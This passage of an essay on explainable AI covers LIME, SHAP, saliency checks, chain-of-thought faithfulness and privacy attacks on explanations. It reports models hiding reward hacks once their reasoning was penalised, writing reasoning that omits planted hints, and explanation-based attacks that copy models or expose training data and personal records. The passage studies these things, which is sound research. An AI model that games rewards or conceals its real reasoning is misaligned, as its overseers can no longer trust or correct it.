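The error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the task is complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation has to be long, and people can read and remember only a limited amount. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. However, they measure complexity by how much information it takes to specify a typical output once the input is known. This is a lot for an essay or a picture but at most about one bit for a decision to approve or refuse a loan, so their inequality sets no practical limit on explaining a lending model.

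### Where LIME's simple model can fail

Ribeiro and colleagues measure how far LIME's simple model g departs from the black box f by adding up squared errors over many variants z of the case:

misfit = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance between the variant and the real case. The width σ determines how quickly a variant's influence falls with distance. With a small σ, nearly all the influential variants have a debt ratio above 0.5, and LIME calculates a penalty of 1.6 per missed payment. With a larger σ, variants on both sides of the threshold influence the estimate.

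To see what happens then, take four variants with an income of 30 and give them equal weight. The best-fitting linear formula is wrong by 0.4 on every one:

| Debt ratio | Missed payments | Model's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | −4.4 | −4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

This fit subtracts 1.2 points for each missed payment, which is wrong for every applicant. But it correctly predicts that the refused applicant would gain 2.2 points by cutting the debt ratio to 0.4, whereas the narrow explanation predicts a gain of only 0.6.

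Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how badly the explanation fits the variants and showing the result to the user, which would at least warn the loan officer about the errors of 0.4. The features used in an explanation can also be too crude. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of regions in the picture can explain why.

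An incomplete explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the program's accuracy did not indicate how well it would perform on other data.

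### Where SHAP's division of credit can fail

SHAP calculates the share φ of input i as a weighted average over every set S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

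A simple way to estimate v(S) is to fill in average values for the unknown inputs: an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 0.5 missed payments. Adding the refused applicant's missed payments lowers the score by 2.4 if their debt ratio is already known and by 1.2 if it is not. SHAP averages the two and attributes −1.8 to missed payments. The applicant has 1.5 more missed payments than average, so this is again a reduction of 1.2 per missed payment. The additional effect of having both high debt and missed payments belongs to neither input alone, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

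Lundberg and Lee note that filling in averages assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. The revised formula is not linear. Suppose that half of all applicants have a debt ratio of 0.2 and half have 0.6, which still averages 0.4. Calculating the expected score properly, while still treating the inputs as independent, gives different attributions for the same decision:

| Input | With averages filled in | With expected scores |
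|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Missed payments | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Total | −3.8 | −3.6 |

Lundberg and Lee based their claim that SHAP is the only method with its three properties on earlier results in game theory. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that their paper does not itself prove the claim, and gives it a more rigorous treatment. Uniqueness guarantees that the shares add up consistently once someone has defined v(S). It does not determine how to define v(S), nor does it mean that a share predicts what would happen if the applicant changed something.

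### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to identify the same inputs as most important, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, though they did not expect the numbers to match.

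Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 inputs, than on criminal-justice data, which had seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both divided the picture into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or a version of "I don't know".

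Later work suggests that much of this disagreement is expected rather than a sign of error, because the methods often calculate different quantities (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In the loan example, one more missed payment would lower the applicant's score by 1.6 points, while missed payments account for 1.8 points of the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Both figures are correct. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way and treat unknown inputs alike before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

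Some of the variation is random, because LIME and the common approximation of SHAP rely on samples, and a second run on the same case gives slightly different numbers. Martens and colleagues give the example of two SHAP runs on one credit decision that gave different lists of important inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this random variation with repeated runs, then tested whether replacing exact numbers with ranges changed the explanations more. The replacement changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than random noise in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. Most cases received a materially different SHAP attribution, although between 0.8% and 5.8% of predictions switched category and the overall ranking of inputs barely changed.

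Explanations can also differ because of the model itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions, and found that the attributions could still differ depending on the type of model. SHAP may have been right about each of them, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a bank that switched to another type of model could then refuse the same applicant again and give different reasons.

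### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases.
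- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case. The theorem does not apply to LIME.

Suppose a model's only input is income. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's score is −1 and the average is 1, the attribution is −2. It would be the same whether increasing income from 30 to 31 raised or lowered the score.

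The theorem makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some comparison values outside the range of changes in question. The model must also come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a function made of straight segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart satisfies:

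specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the test cannot guarantee better results than guessing. Someone who knows the model is linear can do better, and so can someone who asks only about tiny changes and uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input.

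A worst-case result doesn't show how the methods perform on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

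An alternative to a simple explanation is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For example, a bank can find directly that a refused applicant would score −1.2 with one missed payment and 0.4 with none. This works well for someone with a specific question about a few inputs, but not for someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing a model's output to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing the output to groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. For example, income may matter more than debt ratio in one model and less in another equally good one, so a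 fixed ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs tied.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They can nearly eliminate reversals by averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, but they then have to report some features as tied. The average describes the group of models, but a refused applicant needs to know about the one the bank used. A ranking that changes when the model is retrained can still be accurate for that single model. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly summarise Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both.

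### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after.

Maps based on plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's later layers. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM still produced almost the same maps. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. With Integrated Gradients, randomizing several layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values but left a bird's outline visible, so a person judging the maps by eye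 could easily have missed the difference.

Researchers still test explanation maps by randomizing a network's weights. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a network designed to be interpretable changed substantially when its weights were randomized. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it represents their effect correctly.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which all seven saliency methods tested on chest X-rays did significantly worse than radiologists. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because if a network relied on a hospital's watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark and disagree with the radiologist. The paper also reports that the same method can give more repeatable maps on one network design than on another, so a hospital can't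 assume that a method tested on one system will work on the next.

### Gödel's theorem and the length of a calculation

Abedin connects the category of completeness with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, following a 2020 paper by D'Acquisto. Abedin takes the theorem to suggest that logics built on axioms "cannot be proved or explained in formal systems (such as an algorithm)".

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies only to formal systems that are consistent (they never prove a contradiction), have axioms a program can list, and can express and prove enough basic arithmetic. Every such system has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove, though a stronger system can often prove that statement. Gödel's original 1931 proof needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936. The theorem does not imply that nobody can explain an algorithm.

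When a model processes an application, it carries out a finite calculation. Anyone can write down each step and prove with ordinary arithmetic that the refused applicant scores −2.8. The same is true in principle of a large neural network, but the calculation is far longer. A network with a billion parameters may perform about a billion multiplications for a single output, and a person who checked one per second would need about 32 years. They would know that the calculation was correct but might still have no idea what it meant.

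Claims about every possible input are harder to check, usually because there are too many inputs to test one by one. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, for example, has 2^400 possible versions, or about 10^120. Logic limits what any general method can establish about programs with unlimited memory and running time, but a fixed network with inputs of limited size is not such a program. Abedin's practical warning that developers cannot foresee every dangerous state of a complex system therefore holds without relying on Gödel's theorems.

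### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Critics of post-hoc explanations in medicine argue that because these explanations only approximate the system's reasoning, they give doctors the appearance of understanding without the substance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing that reasoning. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet colleagues rely on them. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false.

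Hatherley and colleagues also cite experimental results. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when an AI system's predictions came with saliency maps than when they came without them. With the maps, radiologists followed more of the system's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues think this kind of understanding, together with information about how developers built and tested a system, can help doctors justify their decisions.

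The study of radiologists is a favourable case, since Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations improve the accuracy of decisions very little on average. Critics also cite experiments in which explanations with no real content earned about as much trust as genuine ones, and others in which explanations did not reveal that a system relied on an irrelevant pattern. Hatherley and colleagues answer that human explanations have similar faults, and that hospitals can reduce the risk, for example by making doctors reach their own judgement first.

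One objection to the comparison with science is that physicists know roughly when they can ignore friction, because they have measured what happens when they do, whereas doctors often cannot tell how faithful a post-hoc explanation is. The expert testing that Afroogh and colleagues prefer could show that a diagnostic tool is reliable without explaining its reasoning, but it would not by itself help a doctor decide whether a particular prediction is wrong. A saliency map might help if it highlights a shadow that the doctor can examine.

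Simple explanations are easiest to defend when the user can check the output independently. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and ignore a bad saliency map. An applicant refused a loan cannot check the model's output and may spend months paying off debts because an explanation suggested it, so the bank should run the proposed change through the model before recommending it.

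## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A bank could ask a language model to assess the refused applicant and give reasons. The model might write a chain of thought before deciding, or decide first and explain the decision afterwards. An explanation written afterwards is post-hoc, even though the same model writes it. A chain of thought is different because it can be part of the computation that produces the decision.

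### How written steps can affect an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it, so the steps it has already written are among the inputs to its answer. Suppose a model works through the original loan formula and writes 1 + 1.2 − 1.8 − 1.6, which adds up to −1.2, a refusal. If someone changes the 1.8 to 0.18 before the model adds up the terms, it may arrive at 0.42 and approve the loan. Editing a SHAP chart could not reverse a decision in this way, because the chart is not an input to the lending model.

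A language model performs a huge number of calculations for every token, and its written explanation need not include any of them. An applicant's surname could influence the model's decision without appearing in the steps it writes.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it combined a calculation with a memorised pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The paper counts this as a failure of chain of thought. But the description came after the answer and could not have influenced it, so the case is better evidence about post-hoc explanations than about chain of thought.

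### What a faithful chain would have to do

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite could change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the written steps and not from an unstated reason.
- **Completeness:** the chain includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
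- **Soundness:** the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

Completeness does not require a model to write out every internal calculation. Soundness fits less well with the other criteria, because a model that accurately reports its bad reasoning is faithful in the usual sense. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, but later call all four criteria jointly necessary.

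Some failures are visible in the text. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that 21.7% relied on the written steps as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their main method or in an argument that a system was safe. The share was 40% for medical papers, but that is only 14 of 35. The language model GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, so the figures are approximate. Barez and colleagues want researchers to test a chain of thought before treating it as an explanation, and to publish the result. They do not want people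 to stop reading chains of thought.

### Planting a hint

One common test is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer without mentioning it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put the answer itself in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

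A model that doesn't mention a hint in its explanation may have made up its steps to fit that hint. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, writing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so tests that look for a mention of the hint can overstate unfaithfulness. Suppose a hint prompts a model to redo a sum, and the written sum reveals a real mistake and produces a new answer. The written reasoning omits why the model redid the sum, but it correctly shows what determined the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

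How much the omission matters depends on the reader. Someone checking the arithmetic doesn't need to know about the hint, but an auditor checking whether a user's opinion can sway the model does. Passing the test is limited evidence that a model's explanations are complete, because the test covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A model that always acknowledged hints might still never mention that a person's surname affected its answer.

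### Cutting and editing the steps

Researchers can also interfere with a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only chains in which the written reasoning had improved the answer.

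Most of the change usually came from a single sentence, which took the model from no firm answer to its final one. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. One model, gemma-4-26B, often reached it after only 13–23% of the text, and another, gpt-oss-20b, after 43–68%. After the boundary, the model often appears to check its work carefully and question its result, but its answer barely changes. These passages could make an answer more convincing without contributing to it. However, a genuine check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged, so cutting the chain cannot show whether the checking was genuine.

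The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, either before or after the boundary, and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, numbers altered before the boundary | Same answer, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly mattered more, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to recover. When they altered the late numbers, they left the correct early steps in place. The late steps also had some effect, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when half of their numbers were wrong.

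A more general weakness of editing tests is that the model did not write the altered chain and may silently correct it or reach the answer by another route. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the original steps were useless. A changed answer shows that the model used the steps, but not that it wrote down everything else it used.

The results partly support a more favourable view of chains of thought. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that chains are often unfaithful. If a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, its chain will probably contain some of the reasoning that produced the answer, and Scalena and colleagues selected chains from problems like this. Visible reasoning may nevertheless be becoming a less dependable guide to how models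 reach their answers. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

### Comparing the text with the internal computation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions directly and again after writing a chain of thought. The researchers identified which internal concepts were active both times, removed these shared concepts from the calculation, and measured the effect:

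Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared concepts

A large Δp means that the model's direct answer relied on concepts that were also active when it answered with a chain of thought. Removing these shared concepts did far more damage than removing the same number of other concepts at random. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of Δp, since a high overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than average. In a case study, some of the shared concepts that mattered to the answer did not appear in the written chain. The study used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, so the results may not apply to problems that require written reasoning.

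Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step depends on earlier steps that it does not logically need. Suppose the sixth step of a calculation follows from the fifth alone, but the model would have written something different if the second step had been different. The model then has a dependence that the chain does not show. If D₁ is the information that steps draw from such unneeded earlier steps, and D₂ is the information they draw from the steps that support them, then:

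unfaithful share = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

The model tended to be less certain of its answer when the answer depended more on unneeded steps. This dependence was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is not good evidence of a faithful chain of reasoning. The measure takes the question as given and covers only dependence between steps. A hint in the question could therefore influence the answer without increasing the unfaithful share.

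### Checking what an explanation predicts

An explanation also implies how the model would behave in other cases. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of two missed payments, the same application with no missed payments should do better, and the bank can test this by running it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats faithful self-description as this kind of agreement between a model's descriptions of itself and its behaviour. For instance, if a model writes that it would refuse one request but not another, researchers can make both requests to check.

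This test needs no access to the model's internal computation, but it works only if the explanation is specific, because a vague one such as "The applicant's overall position was weak" is compatible with almost any result. A correct prediction shows only that the model has described its behaviour accurately. The model that added 36 and 59 could have correctly predicted its answers to many other sums while giving a wrong explanation of how it produced them.

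### When training rewards better-looking reasoning

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends partly on the written reasoning, a model can improve its score by changing what it writes there without changing the rest of its behaviour.

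Suppose the bank trains a model to decide on loans and does not want it to use postcodes. The model earns 1 point for each correct decision and loses 0.2 points whenever its reasoning mentions a postcode. It is right 85% of the time if it uses postcodes and 80% if it does not.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ignores postcodes | 0.80 |
| Uses postcodes and mentions them | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 |
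| Uses postcodes without mentioning them | 0.85 |

Training on this score favours a model that uses postcodes without mentioning them. Without the deduction, a model that uses postcodes would score 0.85 whether or not its reasoning mentioned them. The bank's penalty makes the explanations look better but removes the evidence of the problem. Training on users' ratings could have a similar effect by rewarding whatever sounds convincing. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, more persuasive wording did not make people's decisions more accurate.

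Something similar happened at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run:

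- terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions;
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
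| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, shortcuts the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. The number of suspicious words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model used plainer words or mentioned a shortcut once instead of several times. Cheating had probably increased, but anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

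Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not show how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals a shortcut. Even at the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning remained useful. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Users may not benefit directly from this policy, because a company may hide the reasoning from them for other reasons.

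A model's reasoning can become misleading even if nobody sets out to penalise particular statements. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat on their training tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a standard way to discourage a model from straying far from how it wrote before training. With the penalty, the model cheated while its chain of thought described solving the problem legitimately, possibly because the original model would seldom have written about cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning incurred a smaller penalty.

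### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers could instead reward accurate explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's answers with and without it.

In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It first answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Suppose that adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should then mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should not mention the word. The training reward follows this rule:

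| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | Reward | No reward |
| Word did not change the answer | No reward | Reward |

Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether the inserted words changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned them. A model that always mentions the words, or never does, scores 0. Training raised the correlation from near 0 to as much as 0.664, and as much as 0.691 on question sets held out of training. If the words change the answer in half of all cases and both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that about 83% of explanations are right about whether the words changed the answer, compared with 50% at a correlation of 0.

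The researchers also trained models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The predictions became about as accurate as the best explanations from reinforcement learning, with a correlation above 0.66. But when these models explained their decisions, they still had trouble mentioning the words they had correctly identified as influential, so detecting an influence was not enough to make a model disclose it. Reinforcement learning did lead to disclosure, and the researchers found no sign that the models were exploiting the reward by copying the question or cutting their explanations short.

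The training carried over poorly from one kind of influence to another. After learning to disclose the influence of randomly inserted words, Llama3.1-8B became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on stated opinions did not make either model better at disclosing the influence of inserted words. The models also explained their decisions after making them, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a long chain of thought that helps produce the answer.

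In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by saying nothing about a shortcut. Cheah and colleagues test whether a word mattered by running the question without it, so their reward does not favour silence about a real influence. A bank could similarly change the postcode on an application to see whether the decision changes, but it could not reward a model for disclosing an influence that nobody had thought to test.

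## Privacy, copying and gaming

An explanation is useful because it contains information that the output alone does not. The applicant learns from a refusal only that the score was below 0, while a counterfactual explanation also gives them one set of figures that would have passed. Anyone else who sees the explanation gets the same information, including rival lenders and people who want a loan they can't repay. Abedin's category of confidentiality covers the harms this can cause.

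In *SoK*, a review of security research, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compare 25 studies in which researchers used explanations to attack models. In 13 studies they copied a model, in nine they worked out whose records had been used to train it, and in four they reconstructed private information about a person. One study is counted twice because it did both of the first two.

A successful attack does not by itself show that the explanation was at fault, since the attacker might have succeeded anyway. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define a measure of marginal leakage:

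marginal leakage = attack's success with the explanation − attack's success without it

A fair comparison of attacks with and without explanations must give the attacker the same background knowledge and the same number of queries (requests to the model). Many studies change several things at once. In a 2024 attack by Han Liu and colleagues, for example, a version that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations accounted for only part of the improvement.

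### Copying a model

Some explanations of neural networks consist of an input gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the original loan formula, the gradient is the same for every applicant:

(income, debt ratio, missed payments) = (0.04, −3, −0.8)

These are the formula's weights, so a rival who sees one gradient has all of them. The rival then lacks only the constant and can calculate it from a single score. The refused applicant's inputs contribute 1.2 − 1.8 − 1.6 = −2.2 points and the score is −1.2, so the constant is 1.

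Without the gradient, the rival would need the scores of four suitably different applications to find the four numbers. The difference is small here but grows with the number of inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-layer network that reads 784-pixel images. Identifying the network takes one query if the query returns a gradient and an output, but 784 queries if they return only outputs.

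Most models are not linear, but many neural networks are made up of linear pieces, and the gradient for one case reveals only the piece containing that case. The revised loan formula, in which missed payments count double above a debt ratio of 0.5, has two pieces. To copy this formula, a rival would need a gradient from each side of the threshold and would also have to find the threshold.

Milli and colleagues tested how much gradients help in copying a model. Their copies of a small network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. Smoothing the gradients, which makes saliency maps easier to read, gave almost no protection against copying. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold, and they helped very little in one test where the copy had a different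 design from the original.

Counterfactual explanations reveal where a model's decision changes. Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant three of them, each changing one input just enough to bring the score to 0:

| Input | Actual value | Value needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Each change makes up the same shortfall, so a rival who knows that the model is linear can infer that €30,000 of income counts as much as 0.4 of debt ratio or 1.5 missed payments. That is enough to reproduce every approval and refusal, though not the scores. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so a real explanation would show 0 and leave their weight less certain. Giving the applicant a variety of changes to choose from therefore also helps a rival copy the model.

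Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals to copy neural networks trained on real data. They measured agreement, the share of cases in which the copy and the original give the same answer. For a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals gave about 93% agreement, even when the copier knew only each attribute's separate distribution. Agreement fell to about 85% when the copier knew nothing about the data. For a model that predicted credit-card defaults, agreement reached about 98% when the copier had realistic customer records to submit. A copy trained on 4,948 answers without counterfactuals reached only 88.5%.

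This comparison probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals. The copy trained without them was 77.9% accurate, and about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default. It may therefore have predicted "no default" for everyone, in which case it reached 88.5% agreement without learning to tell customers apart. The copy of the income model has the same weakness. The 98% figure still shows that counterfactuals can be enough to make a close copy, but a better attack without them might also have produced a closer copy.

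Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers later recovered decision trees, a simple type of model, exactly from counterfactuals that described the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. Copying a complex model can still take millions of queries. In one attack on an image classifier, gradients cut the number needed for a given accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

### Finding out who was in the training data

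Explanations given to other people can expose the past borrowers whose records the bank used to train its model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had sought help with debt, membership alone would reveal that a person had sought that help.

These attacks work because models often fit their training data more closely than new cases. A lending model's prediction may be more confident for a past borrower in that data than for a similar applicant outside it, and a counterfactual gives a rough measure of that confidence. The more a record has to change before the decision changes, the more likely the record is to come from the training data.

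*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on a model that used brain signals to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The attack was right about membership 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them, a marginal leakage of 19 percentage points.

Other results are much weaker. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues in which attackers used the distance to a counterfactual to infer who was in the training data. On data about home-equity credit, one version of the attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about five out of every six people it flagged would have been members. On data about incomes and diabetes, several versions did little better than chance.

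Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm, because an attack may identify a few people with near certainty while doing no better than guessing on everyone else. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. They also note that unusual records tend to leak more, so a borrower with an uncommon history may be at greater risk than the average suggests.

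### Reconstructing a person's details

An explanation can also expose the person it is about, even if their record never trained the model. Suppose the refused applicant asks for advice online and posts the bank's SHAP chart, having removed their income and debts. If the bank uses the original loan formula, anyone who knows the weights and averages can reverse the SHAP calculation:

value = average value + attribution ÷ weight

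- Income: 40 + (−0.4 ÷ 0.04) = 30
- Debt ratio: 0.4 + (−0.6 ÷ −3) = 0.6
- Missed payments: 0.5 + (−1.2 ÷ −0.8) = 2

The chart contains the applicant's whole record in another form. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Toma and Kikuchi, which showed that an attacker can reconstruct the record exactly if the model is linear and the Shapley values are exact. For complex models and approximate values, an attacker has to estimate how the explanations relate to the inputs by submitting other inputs and studying the results. Xinjian Luo and colleagues did this in 2022 with explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They generally had the most success recovering the most important inputs, which are also the ones an applicant most wants to know about.

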